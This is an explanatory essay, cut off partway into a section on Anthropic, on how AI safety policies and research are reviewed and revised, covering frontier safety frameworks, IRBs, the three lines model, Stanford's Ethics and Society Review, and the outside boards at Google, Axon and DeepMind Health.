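# How research organisations review and revise their AI safety policies

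## Who reviews an AI safety policy, and what they review

An AI safety policy, which companies often call a framework, sets out how an organisation that builds AI systems will assess and limit their risks. Each promise in it, such as testing a model before release, is a safety commitment. The first such policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

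Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Eight contain conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. All twelve address accountability and policy updates, though METR counts a stated intention to set up oversight as enough. So the companies expect somebody to check and change these policies, but they differ in who does this and how much power the reviewers have.

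### A promise about weapons

A reviewer in an AI organisation may review a research project, a decision about a model, or the safety policy itself. For a project, the reviewer considers whether the team should run the study with the data and precautions it proposes. Decisions about a model include whether to train it further or release it. For the policy, the reviewer considers whether the commitments are the right ones, whether people kept them, and whether the wording should change. A company can follow its policy fully when it releases a model and still have a poor policy.

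The leaders of Larkfield, an invented company, worry that their chatbot might help somebody make a biological weapon. They commit in writing to test, before releasing a new model, whether it gives significant help with such weapons to a person with an undergraduate science degree. If it does, Larkfield will hold the release until safeguards are in place. Real thresholds are much like this one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes one from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (since revised) about significant help for people "with basic technical backgrounds", and one from OpenAI about help for novices, measured against the tools available in 2021.

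In Larkfield's first test, three biologists put 200 questions to the model and judge that its answers add little to a textbook. A committee of managers approves the release. Over the next eight months, engineers train the model further and give it a web browser and software for planning experiments. Nobody repeats the biology test, because the engineers call each change an update and the commitment covers only a "new model". Then an employee tries the old questions on the current system and finds the answers far more useful than before.

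Nobody at Larkfield broke the commitment, and the release decision was sound given the evidence at the time. The fault lies in the wording, which doesn't define "new", mention tools, or cover the months when staff used the model before the public did. Larkfield rewrites it so that testers must run the test before staff first use a model, before its release, and after any update that adds a tool or raises the model's score on an agreed benchmark by more than a set amount. Each of these is a review trigger, which is anything that starts a review, whether a date, a rise in capability, a release or an incident. The new wording also considers the system's maturity stage, which is how far it has come from proposal through prototype, internal use and public release to stable service.

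The revision could instead have weakened the policy. With a competitor's launch approaching, Larkfield's managers might have changed "significant help" to "significantly more help than rival products give", and the same model would have passed. Either edit takes a few minutes, so the people who must approve it matter as much as the biologists who run the test.

### Why an IRB rarely covers this work

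At most US research institutions, including universities, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects. Under the governing regulation, reproduced in the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB can approve a study, require changes or reject it. The institution's officials can stop a study the IRB has approved, but they cannot authorise one without its approval. An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. It reviews many ongoing studies at least once a year.

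Most AI research never reaches this committee. A human subject is a living person whom the investigator studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A team that trains a model on public text and measures its answers will often have no such subject. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report from Stanford that IRBs like the university's treat work on algorithms, rather than on human behaviour, as outside human-subjects research. The regulation also covers only research that a federal body conducts, supports or regulates, so a company spending its own money will usually fall outside it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that computer scientists have historically had few IRBs, although surveys suggest that people generally find the boards useful.

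Even an IRB with jurisdiction cannot rule on the question that a safety policy addresses. When its members weigh a study's risks, they should leave aside "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose Larkfield and a federally funded university recruit sixty students to attempt harmless laboratory tasks, half of them with the model's help. The IRB would ask whether the students had consented, whether the laboratory was safe and whether their records would stay private, but it would have no say on whether the public should get the model.

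SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, observed in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that in practice IRBs regularly consider risks to people who are not subjects, such as the family of a volunteer in a vaccine trial. It recommended that they do so where the risk is more than minimal, but wanted that duty limited in scope. It also acknowledged that studies of data that can't be traced to individuals escape IRB review even when the findings may harm a group, and it left those harms to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors. In an AI company, the sponsor, the institution and the investigators' employer are usually the same organisation.

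### The three lines

Banks, airlines and many other businesses use the three lines model to divide up the work of checking risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, maintains the model and issued a new version on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The first line is the people who run the work and own its risks. The second is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, a unit that checks whether the organisation's own controls work and reports directly to the board of directors rather than to the managers it checks. Internal auditors may give advice but may not make management's decisions (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

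In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out who would fill these roles in an AI company. Under his scheme, Larkfield's first line would run from the research lead who trains the model up to the chief technology officer. The chief risk officer's staff and the compliance lawyers would form the second line, helping to write the test procedure and questioning the research lead's results. An internal auditor, in the third line, would then pull the records of every update and check which updates had a biology test. She would also look for holes in the policy, since Schuett gives the third line the job of finding ways around a company's rules before somebody uses them.

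The company's board of directors sits above all three lines. It can replace the chief executive, but most of its members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they need their own auditors. Safety committees are harder to place. Schuett puts a company's lawyers in the first line if they make the decisions and in the second if they only advise, and the same test works for a committee. A staff committee that recommends for or against a release belongs to the second line. If it gives the final approval, it is doing management's work and belongs to the first line, so somebody else has to check it.

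An ethics board is a standing group, inside an organisation or appointed by it, that judges the organisation's projects or policies on ethical or safety grounds. It has no fixed place in the three lines model. Schuett would let an ethics board share the third line's work, typically alongside internal audit, if it is independent of management. Trustees who elect directors have a different kind of influence, because they affect who sits on the board of directors, which all three lines answer to.

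In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, three quarters of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. In 2022 Schuett saw no public sign that the medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted it, and he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerned internal audit alone. It came from a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The survey was small and did not count accidents.

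The critics Schuett cites plausibly explain how the model fails. Second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, or work so closely with the people pursuing profit that they become equally willing to take risks. When there are several layers of checking, staff in each may assume that someone in another is dealing with the problem. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, still argued for the third line, but conceded that senior management can capture it and that its value depends on how able the individual auditors are. The Larkfield auditor, for example, will find the missing tests only if she knows enough about AI to see that access to a web browser changes what an AI model can do.

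### What gives an ethics board its power

Few AI companies have a body called an ethics board. Microsoft's Aether Committee, which advises the company's leaders, comes close. Meta's Oversight Board is better known, but it rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Other companies split the work among officers, committees and trustees. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the trustees of a Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the directors. The same design questions arise whatever the body is called. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) sort them into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

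A board's responsibilities determine which decisions it can influence. A board that advises on research priorities can fulfil its role even if the company rejects all its advice. One that reviews each release does so while the company can still withhold a dangerous product, and one that picks directors can eventually change who runs the company. The breadth of a board's responsibilities also matters. Meta's board makes binding decisions about posts, but these don't affect models.

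A company setting up a review board chooses mainly between using employees and creating a separate legal entity. Employees hear of problems early and know whom to ask, but management can dismiss them. Twitter did this in 2022 to several members of its Ethical AI team, in effect closing the team. An external board, usually tied to the company by a contract, is freer to disagree but gets less information by default. Few companies are willing to create one because it would limit their own freedom.

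The most important feature of a review board's membership is who can appoint and remove members. If a board chooses its own successors, the company cannot influence it by waiting for terms to end and replacing the members. A company that can remove a member over an unwelcome ruling may discourage the others from ruling against it. Existing boards have had between 5 and 22 members, and a single conflict of interest matters more on a smaller board. The time members spend on the work also matters, because a board that meets twice a year can comment on a strategy but can hardly check a risk assessment in the week before a launch.

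A very high quorum or majority requirement makes a board more likely to do nothing, and a board that meets only when the company asks may miss an emergency. Whether the board's decisions are binding matters more. A contract gives the board limited power, because a company that breaks it typically owes compensation but cannot be forced to comply. Rights attached to a special class of shares are stronger, and Anthropic's trust holds shares of this kind. A board with neither can still publish its objections, or its members can resign, but the effect depends on whether employees, customers or shareholders care.

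A review board's resources include money, information and access to outside experts. A company that funds its board directly can use the payments as leverage, so there is reason to fund the board several years ahead, as Meta has done through a trust. Information is harder to secure because managers may leave things out, send them late or bury them in a long document, intentionally or not. A board can cross-check what it receives by talking to employees, reading internal audit's findings or hiring a firm to investigate, but that takes time and money. I expect many boards that look strong in their charters to be weakest in their resources.

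### Reviewers inside and outside

Internal review is carried out by people the organisation employs or appoints. An ethics board of outside professors is therefore still internal review if the organisation appointed them, even if they are independent-minded. Internal audit is a narrower term for a function that tests the organisation's controls and reports to its board.

In an external review, an outside party judges a document or argument that the organisation supplies, such as a risk report, in which a developer periodically makes its case for how much risk its current models pose and why it is going ahead. In an external audit, an outside party tests the organisation's conduct against a stated criterion, with access to the underlying evidence. Larkfield would get an external review if it sent its test results to a biosecurity institute for comment, and an external audit if the institute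 could check every update against the commitment using the company's own records. An audit would reveal that eight months of updates had gone by without a test, but a review would reveal this only if Larkfield disclosed it.

Internal and external review can overlap, since an internal audit function can commission an outside firm. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the choice of where to source auditors as a balance between independence and the security of the company's information. An auditor's access to information and reporting line are usually more informative than whether the audit is called internal or external.

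Universities, companies with outside advisers and the largest AI developers have quite different rules for how safety policies change and who must agree before a commitment becomes stricter or looser. They also differ on how often to review a system and whether insiders or outsiders review it better. A yearly review may suit a stable service but come far too late for a model that gains new abilities every month. Insiders usually know more, but outsiders usually have less to lose by objecting.

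## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: review before research is funded

At Stanford University, a panel of professors called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) reviews AI research for the risks to society that an IRB must leave aside. The idea came from an email that Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, wrote about an unsuccessful grant application. She remarked that IRBs were concerned with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, recalls in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he kept thinking about the remark until he had a plan to tie ethics review to grant money. He took the plan to Margaret Levi, a political scientist, and then to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. HAI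 put them in touch with David Magnus, a bioethicist, and the pilot began in spring 2020.

The founders tied the review to funding because this gave them leverage over researchers who would never volunteer for one. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that checklists and drop-in sessions reach only people who already care, and that conferences that require an ethics statement receive it only after the research is finished. But researchers of all kinds often seek funding. The founders suggest that a company could attach a similar review to permission to hire staff. For a company that trains large models, computing time would be another obvious choice.

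### From the statement to the money

Applicants attach a statement of about one page to their grant proposal, describing the main risks to society, to groups within it and to people elsewhere in the world. For each risk, they name a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it and a specific commitment for their own project. The panel's instructions to applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, give the example of a sensing algorithm that employers might use for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to run the algorithm on the user's device and keep all the data there. The founders began to require principles and commitments because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

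HAI first judges the proposals on academic merit and sends the panel only those it would like to fund. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. Members of the first panel came from nine departments, including medicine, anthropology and philosophy. The readers write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the scores, which applicants never see, to help pick the hardest cases for a panel meeting.

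All applicants receive the readers' comments anonymously. If the panel has few concerns, it recommends the project immediately. Otherwise the researchers must reply, and the chairs pass the reply to the readers and continue the exchange by email or in a meeting. This takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, and the researchers' replies, which often include new commitments, become addenda to their statement. The panel then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

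The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision, and its executive leaders settle any deadlock between the panel and a research team. This makes the panel weaker than an IRB, whose refusal university officials cannot overrule. A team that is denied HAI funding can also do the same research with funding from another source.

One team from medicine and electrical engineering wanted to sense stress at work without invasive equipment. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers could misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team explained how it would protect its data, but not what it would do early in the project about risks that would arise outside the laboratory. It finally promised to describe the privacy features of its design, and why they matter,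 in every paper from the project, which the panel accepted. The promise may influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from building a version without those features.

### The first-year evaluation

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked 16 teams (39%) to revise, including all six seeking large grants, and three of the seed teams went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

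Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received 26 responses from 23 of the 35 projects. Researchers who were on neither the panel nor HAI's faculty also interviewed 16 grantees. All 26 survey respondents were willing to submit future proposals to the panel, though about eight would do so only if HAI required it. Fifteen (58%) agreed at least somewhat that the process had influenced the design of their project. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few responses, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Of the six respondents whom the panel had asked to revise, four (67%) said the same.

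Grantees reported more modest effects in the interviews. Four of the 16 named a specific change they had made, and two of those described major changes. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the process to shape their work. Five thought it had changed nothing, and the last had already collected the data that worried the panel.

Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, led one of the projects that changed. Her team was designing buildings that sense their occupants' feelings and adapt to them. The panel worried that employers might use the sensors to monitor staff. Billington's team then looked for new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data, and began studying how people do and don't want their data used, as she explained in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021).

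Bernstein and colleagues also sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals by type. For each of the six most common risks, the table gives the number of proposals in which the researchers named it themselves and the number in which panellists added it.

| Risk | Named by researchers | Added by panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Too little involvement of the people affected | 13 | 8 |
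| Misuse of the technology | 10 | 8 |
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to an IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |

Researchers were good at spotting gaps in their data but often missed that a working system could still harm a particular group. They also wrote at length about risks to study participants, which the IRB would review anyway.

### What grant applicants can tell us

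Applicants can reliably report how much work the process took and whether it made them think of something new. One engineer found the last round of replies "a little bit like busy work", while others wanted more guidance. Applicants' willingness to go through the review again suggests that writing a page and a few emails is a tolerable burden, at least for this group, all of whose projects the panel supported.

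The survey results are weak evidence on whether the review made research safer. The evaluation had no comparison group, and nobody recorded the researchers' attitudes before the review, so some of those who reported an influence might have made the same changes anyway. A few had applied to HAI partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. A third of the seed projects didn't respond, and the survey left out the large grants, where the panel had asked every team to revise. Respondents may also have wanted more funding from HAI, which would have given them a reason not to criticise its requirements.

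The panel's written comments are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised at least one risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. A second coder independently sorted a sample of the documents and agreed almost entirely with the first. The comments are good evidence that outside readers notice risks that a research team misses. They don't establish whether those risks were serious or whether the researchers reduced them, and nobody has tested whether different panellists would raise the same concerns.

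### Five years of proposals

In November 2024 the panel's leaders and colleagues at HAI advised the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of research, on how to consider ethical and social risks when awarding grants. By then the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was identified as a risk in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures combine the applicants' statements with the panellists' comments and use new categories, so they don't show whether any risk has become more common since the first year.

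One lesson was that researchers without ethical training need a good template. After the first year, the panel had added common risks and sample mitigations to its instructions. A team building an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals used one of these examples to work out that somebody could use its tool to design poisons. Another lesson was to consider a technology in the setting where people will use it. For an AI tool that diagnoses cancer, for instance, the discussion turned to whether insurers might use the results to deny claims.

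The third lesson concerned how much work the reviews take. Magnus had warned in 2021 that reviewing 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 4,000. Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF add one or two reviewers to its existing panels, which might take less time than setting up a separate process. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, who include several of the panel's leaders, worry in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (2025) that such reviews will become a perfunctory checklist as they grow.

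HAI still uses the panel. Applicants for its 2026 seed grants of up to $75,000 had to include a one-page statement, and the panel's recommendation is one of seven selection criteria listed in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*. There is less evidence of adoption elsewhere. According to CASBS's *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022), the founders hoped that other universities would copy the model, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported its expansion. But when Waeiss and colleagues listed similar processes three years later, they named no other university, only the European Research Council and NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

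The European Union developed its version independently of Stanford. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the process used in the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020. Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed it. Complex cases received a fuller assessment. Large funders can therefore run reviews of this kind, though they rely on staff and paid experts, while Stanford relies on its professors' spare time.

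### Does the review come too early?

Researchers change their methods and find new uses for their results, so a panel that reads only the proposal may miss the most important risks. Huang and Wittmayer (2026) make this point about research that scholars carry out with communities, where ethical problems often appear after approval as partnerships and expectations change. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that some researchers treat approval as a hurdle to clear before the real work starts, and propose adding a second, retrospective review of what the researchers did.

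The Stanford panel's designers reply that a review can change most at the beginning. Once researchers have settled on their data, their model, the people they consult and their measure of success, they are reluctant to start again. Even at the proposal stage, the panel's advice came too late for the grantee who had already collected the data. A large project on AI tutors shows the benefit of early review. The panel noticed that a tutor trained to keep students engaged might concentrate on those most likely to stay and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project and to test the system with diverse groups, which is much easier to arrange before anyone has trained the tutor.

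The reply is a good reason to review early, but not to review only once. A panel reading Larkfield's first proposal could have asked for a biology test and a rule about when to repeat it. It couldn't have known that engineers would later give the model a web browser, or how much more useful the model's answers would become. Early review works best for risks that follow from a project's purpose and design, and badly for abilities that nobody can measure until the model exists. Most capability thresholds concern such abilities.

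In the toxicity project, a risk remained after the first review. The researchers had promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel urged them to do more. They consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel, which started work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This was a good outcome, but it depended on a conscientious team. The founders had tied the review to funding so that it wouldn't depend on volunteers, but once HAI has released the money, researchers return to the panel only if they choose to.

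### Whether anyone checks the promises

In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues planned to have researchers update the panel in their annual grant reports, so that it could see whether a project had changed enough to need another discussion. Levi was also considering ways to help researchers who discovered new risks partway through their projects.

HAI's published rules for 2026 contain no such check. Seed grants last a year, and holders must submit a final report thirty days after their project ends. The report must cover their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but it needn't cover the mitigations they promised, and it comes too late to change the work. The larger grants offer a better opportunity to check. In Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, teams that have received up to $500,000 compete after a year for up to $2 million more, and must submit a progress report and attend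 an interview. HAI could ask at that stage whether they had kept their commitments, but the rules don't mention it.

There is no public sign that anyone systematically checks whether researchers carry out their mitigations. Neither the first-year evaluation nor the 2024 advice to the NSF gives a figure for how many did. The panel's leaders have a principled reason not to police researchers. Waeiss and colleagues argue that researchers are the only people present at every stage of their work, and that relying on a regulator encourages them to leave responsibility for the ethics of that work to the regulator. They add that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants.

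The panel could check on teams without penalising them. If it asked each team a year later what it had done, it would learn which of its suggestions researchers follow and which they drop. Under *42 U.S.C. § 19052*, the NSF's director must already encourage grant holders to update their view of a project's risks in their annual reports, though grant holders don't have to do so. The European Research Council goes further with ethically complex projects and writes the promised mitigations into the grant contract.

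## Boards with outside members at Google, Axon and DeepMind Health

Stanford's panel has some leverage because researchers want the money that HAI releases on its recommendation. Google, DeepMind Health (a British medical business owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) and the police-equipment maker Axon each appointed a board of outsiders who had nothing similar to withhold. The outsiders could advise, and at DeepMind Health they could also investigate, but each company decided how to respond to its board's advice and findings. All three boards ended within a few years, for different reasons.

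### Google's council never met

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, wrote that the council would consider the hardest questions arising under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the chief executive of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

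The council could only advise. It was meant to complement an existing Google team that made initial assessments and a group of senior executives who handled the hardest cases (9to5Google, 2019). Its first meeting would still have been useful. Bryson (2019), a member, recalled in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the council was going to spend a whole day testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally.

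On April 1 a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Fortune, 2019). The copy in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) has 2,476 signatories. The employees argued that AI harms some groups more than others, and that representatives of vulnerable communities should be central to any effort to prevent this. They also wrote that the person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as a way to ensure "diversity of thought" (Boing Boing, 2019).

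The two sides disagreed about what outside members are for. Google had promised "diverse perspectives" without explaining which differences mattered. A prominent conservative would be a natural choice for a council meant to reflect the range of American political opinion, but if the council was meant to represent the people AI is most likely to harm, the employees had reason to object to someone they considered hostile to those people. The South China Morning Post's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board* reports that the drone executive's appointment caused a separate dispute because it revived concerns about military work. Google had written its AI principles only a year earlier, after a backlash over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense.

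Alessandro Acquisti, the behavioural economist, resigned, saying that the council wasn't the right forum for him. Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. Walker said it couldn't function as Google wanted "in the current environment", and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council had no record and little power, so people had almost nothing to judge it by except its members.

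### What Axon asked its board, and what it announced

Axon makes Tasers, body cameras and software for police forces. Its AI ethics board consisted of AI ethicists, law professors, and advocates of police reform and civil liberties. Fortune (2022) counted twelve members, which fits the board's 8–4 vote shortly before its collapse, though some accounts give eleven.

The board could only advise, but for several years Axon often took its advice. In 2019 the company accepted its recommendation not to put face recognition on body cameras. The nine members who later resigned listed other successes in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, promoted legislation to control licence plate readers, and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. These are the members' own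 claims, and Axon may have had other reasons for some of the decisions.

In the board's last case, Axon asked about a narrow pilot study in which police would use a Taser-armed drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. A majority opposed the idea both times the board considered it, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot a few weeks before the resignations. Members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

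On June 2, 2022, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a new plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, surround those places with cameras, and use AI-powered surveillance to activate the drones. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told WIRED that Axon had never asked the board to review any use in schools. The board had also warned the company for years against constant real-time surveillance, which the plan required.

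Axon had apparently told at least some members about the announcement beforehand, without asking the board to review it. The members wrote that none of them had expected the announcement, but also that they had pleaded with Axon beforehand to pull back. Friedman recalled in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Rick Smith, the chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required".

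Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that society needed something better. He also believed the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He denied exploiting the shootings and said the drone might still be years away. The members replied that the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem and that the surveillance would harm already overpoliced communities.

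Nine members resigned on June 6. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who left over the later plan had not voted against the pilot. Axon halted the project. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes a statement in which the company explained that it had wanted "to initiate a conversation".

The resignations effectively ended the board. Its former members later issued a report repeating their complaint that Axon had broken its promise to consult them. The Markup reported that, by September 2023, Axon had bought a company that makes military drones.

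### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

When DeepMind Health launched in February 2016, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, appointed nine reviewers he didn't know, looking for expertise and a willingness "to yell at us". They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually generous terms. Reviewers signed no secrecy agreement, chose their own subjects and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They also had £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without the company's approval. In return they had to publish an annual report.

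The main product the panel examined was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The alerts came from a standard algorithm that England's National Health Service (NHS) already used, not from machine learning. At the launch of the panel's first report, one reviewer described Streams as using AI and DeepMind had to correct her, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*. The panel also considered machine-learning research projects, including one on eye scans, but most of its detailed checks concerned Streams. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company responds to outside scrutiny than of whether such a panel could judge an AI model's dangerous abilities.

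The reviewers lacked the expertise to test the app's security, so they invited three firms to bid and hired First Base Technologies. Over two weeks, its analysts examined the app, its data connections, the servers, the data centre and DeepMind Health's software development methods. They found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the reviewers published their reports. This was close to an external audit, although DeepMind Health had paid for it and had appointed the outside reviewers who commissioned it. It covered only the systems that DeepMind Health controlled, not the hospital's.

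The same limit affected the panel's most controversial inquiry. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing Streams. A lawyer hired by the panel concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the Royal Free's behalf and had not breached confidence. Any failure to protect the data was therefore a matter for the Royal Free, and the reviewers declined to comment on it further. The UK's data protection regulator agreed about DeepMind's role and ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law.

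In its *Initial comment on the Google DeepMind Independent Reviewers' report*, the campaign group medConfidential accused the reviewers of avoiding everything that DeepMind had done wrong. The charge goes too far, since the panel had criticised the original agreement and the company's failure to calm public fears about Google. But an inquiry into who was legally responsible was too narrow. After the ruling, DeepMind itself admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data and had not recognised that its work should be accountable to patients.

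A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that the company had acted on much of its advice. DeepMind Health had dealt with the security problems and changed Streams to warn users when they lost their signal. It had also replaced an ambiguous yes-or-no button for responding to alerts with three options. The biggest improvement was in public engagement. The company had held workshops and recruited more than fifty patients and carers to a user group. But it still hadn't explained its relationship with Google clearly, and the panel remained unsure how the company planned to make money.

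The reviewers also asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to break its promises, or whether a new chief executive could drop them. They recommended that the company find ways to make its public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google.

*Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented the move as a chance to help many more patients. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that the company also decided to end the panel, because a group focused on the UK was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. That was a sensible reason to change the panel's membership, but it doesn't explain why Google needed no panel. Huppert's *A New model for oversight of technology companies* later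 noted that neither Google Health nor the research group that stayed at DeepMind had used an equivalent approach.

### Consultation, publicity and resignation

| | Google's council | Axon's board | DeepMind Health's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company have to consult? | Google announced no such duty | Yes, according to the chair | Reviewers could investigate what they chose |
| Was the advice public? | Google planned a summary | Members could publish reports | Yes, in annual reports |
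| Who could end the board? | Google | Axon, or the members by leaving | DeepMind and its owner |
| What could members do if ignored? | Resign | Object publicly or resign | Publish their findings or resign |

Axon's duty to consult failed in much the same way as Larkfield's promise to test each "new model". Axon had asked its board about one use of a Taser drone and then announced another, in a different setting and with far more surveillance. A useful duty to consult would specify which changes require a new review and would apply before a public announcement, even of a product that is years away. But clearer wording might not have saved Axon's board, because Friedman already believed that the rule applied and could do nothing to enforce it except object.

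The DeepMind Health reviewers could investigate without being asked, but only matters they knew about. Their freedom from secrecy agreements limited what they could learn. Huppert recalled that Alphabet couldn't tell them about matters that required confidentiality, and a parent company would usually keep a planned reorganisation confidential. A board may need some members who accept limited secrecy about future plans, provided they stay free to publish their conclusions.

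Publicity was the reviewers' main sanction, and it seems to have worked best on problems that DeepMind Health could fix without changing its business. The company improved the app and its work with patients, but was much slower to explain its ties to Google. Journalists and the regulator were also pressing the company, so the panel doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvements. DeepMind and the Royal Free had replaced their original data agreement after critical press coverage, months before the panel's first annual report. Publicity can also hurt a company that cooperates. Huppert thought that journalists were used to sanitised reports and so took the panel's mild criticisms as hints of something worse.

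Resignation is a stronger sanction, but members can use it only once. The departures at Axon drew national attention, and the company halted the drone project. Axon was facing wider criticism too, so it's hard to know how much the resignations contributed. The members who left also lost their access to information about products that Axon was still only considering, which they had valued highly. At Google, Acquisti's resignation probably mattered less than the protest by more than two thousand employees, whom the company could not replace as easily as an adviser.

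None of these sanctions stopped a company from closing its board. When DeepMind agreed to more formal appointment rules in 2018, it kept the final say over new reviewers. A company would have less control if its board had funding for several years, a right for members to choose their successors, or legal power like that of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Without such protections, outside members depend on the continued support of the executives who appointed them. DeepMind Health's reviewers had that support for more than two years, and lost their role when the business moved to Google.

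## Anthropic: repeated revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy

DeepMind Health's reviewers wanted the company's public promises to survive a change of leadership or ownership. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also sets out who may change them. It was the first AI safety policy, and Anthropic had revised it eight times by July 2026.

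### Who can change the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give advance notice or invite comments, so outsiders may first learn of a loosened commitment on the day the change takes effect.

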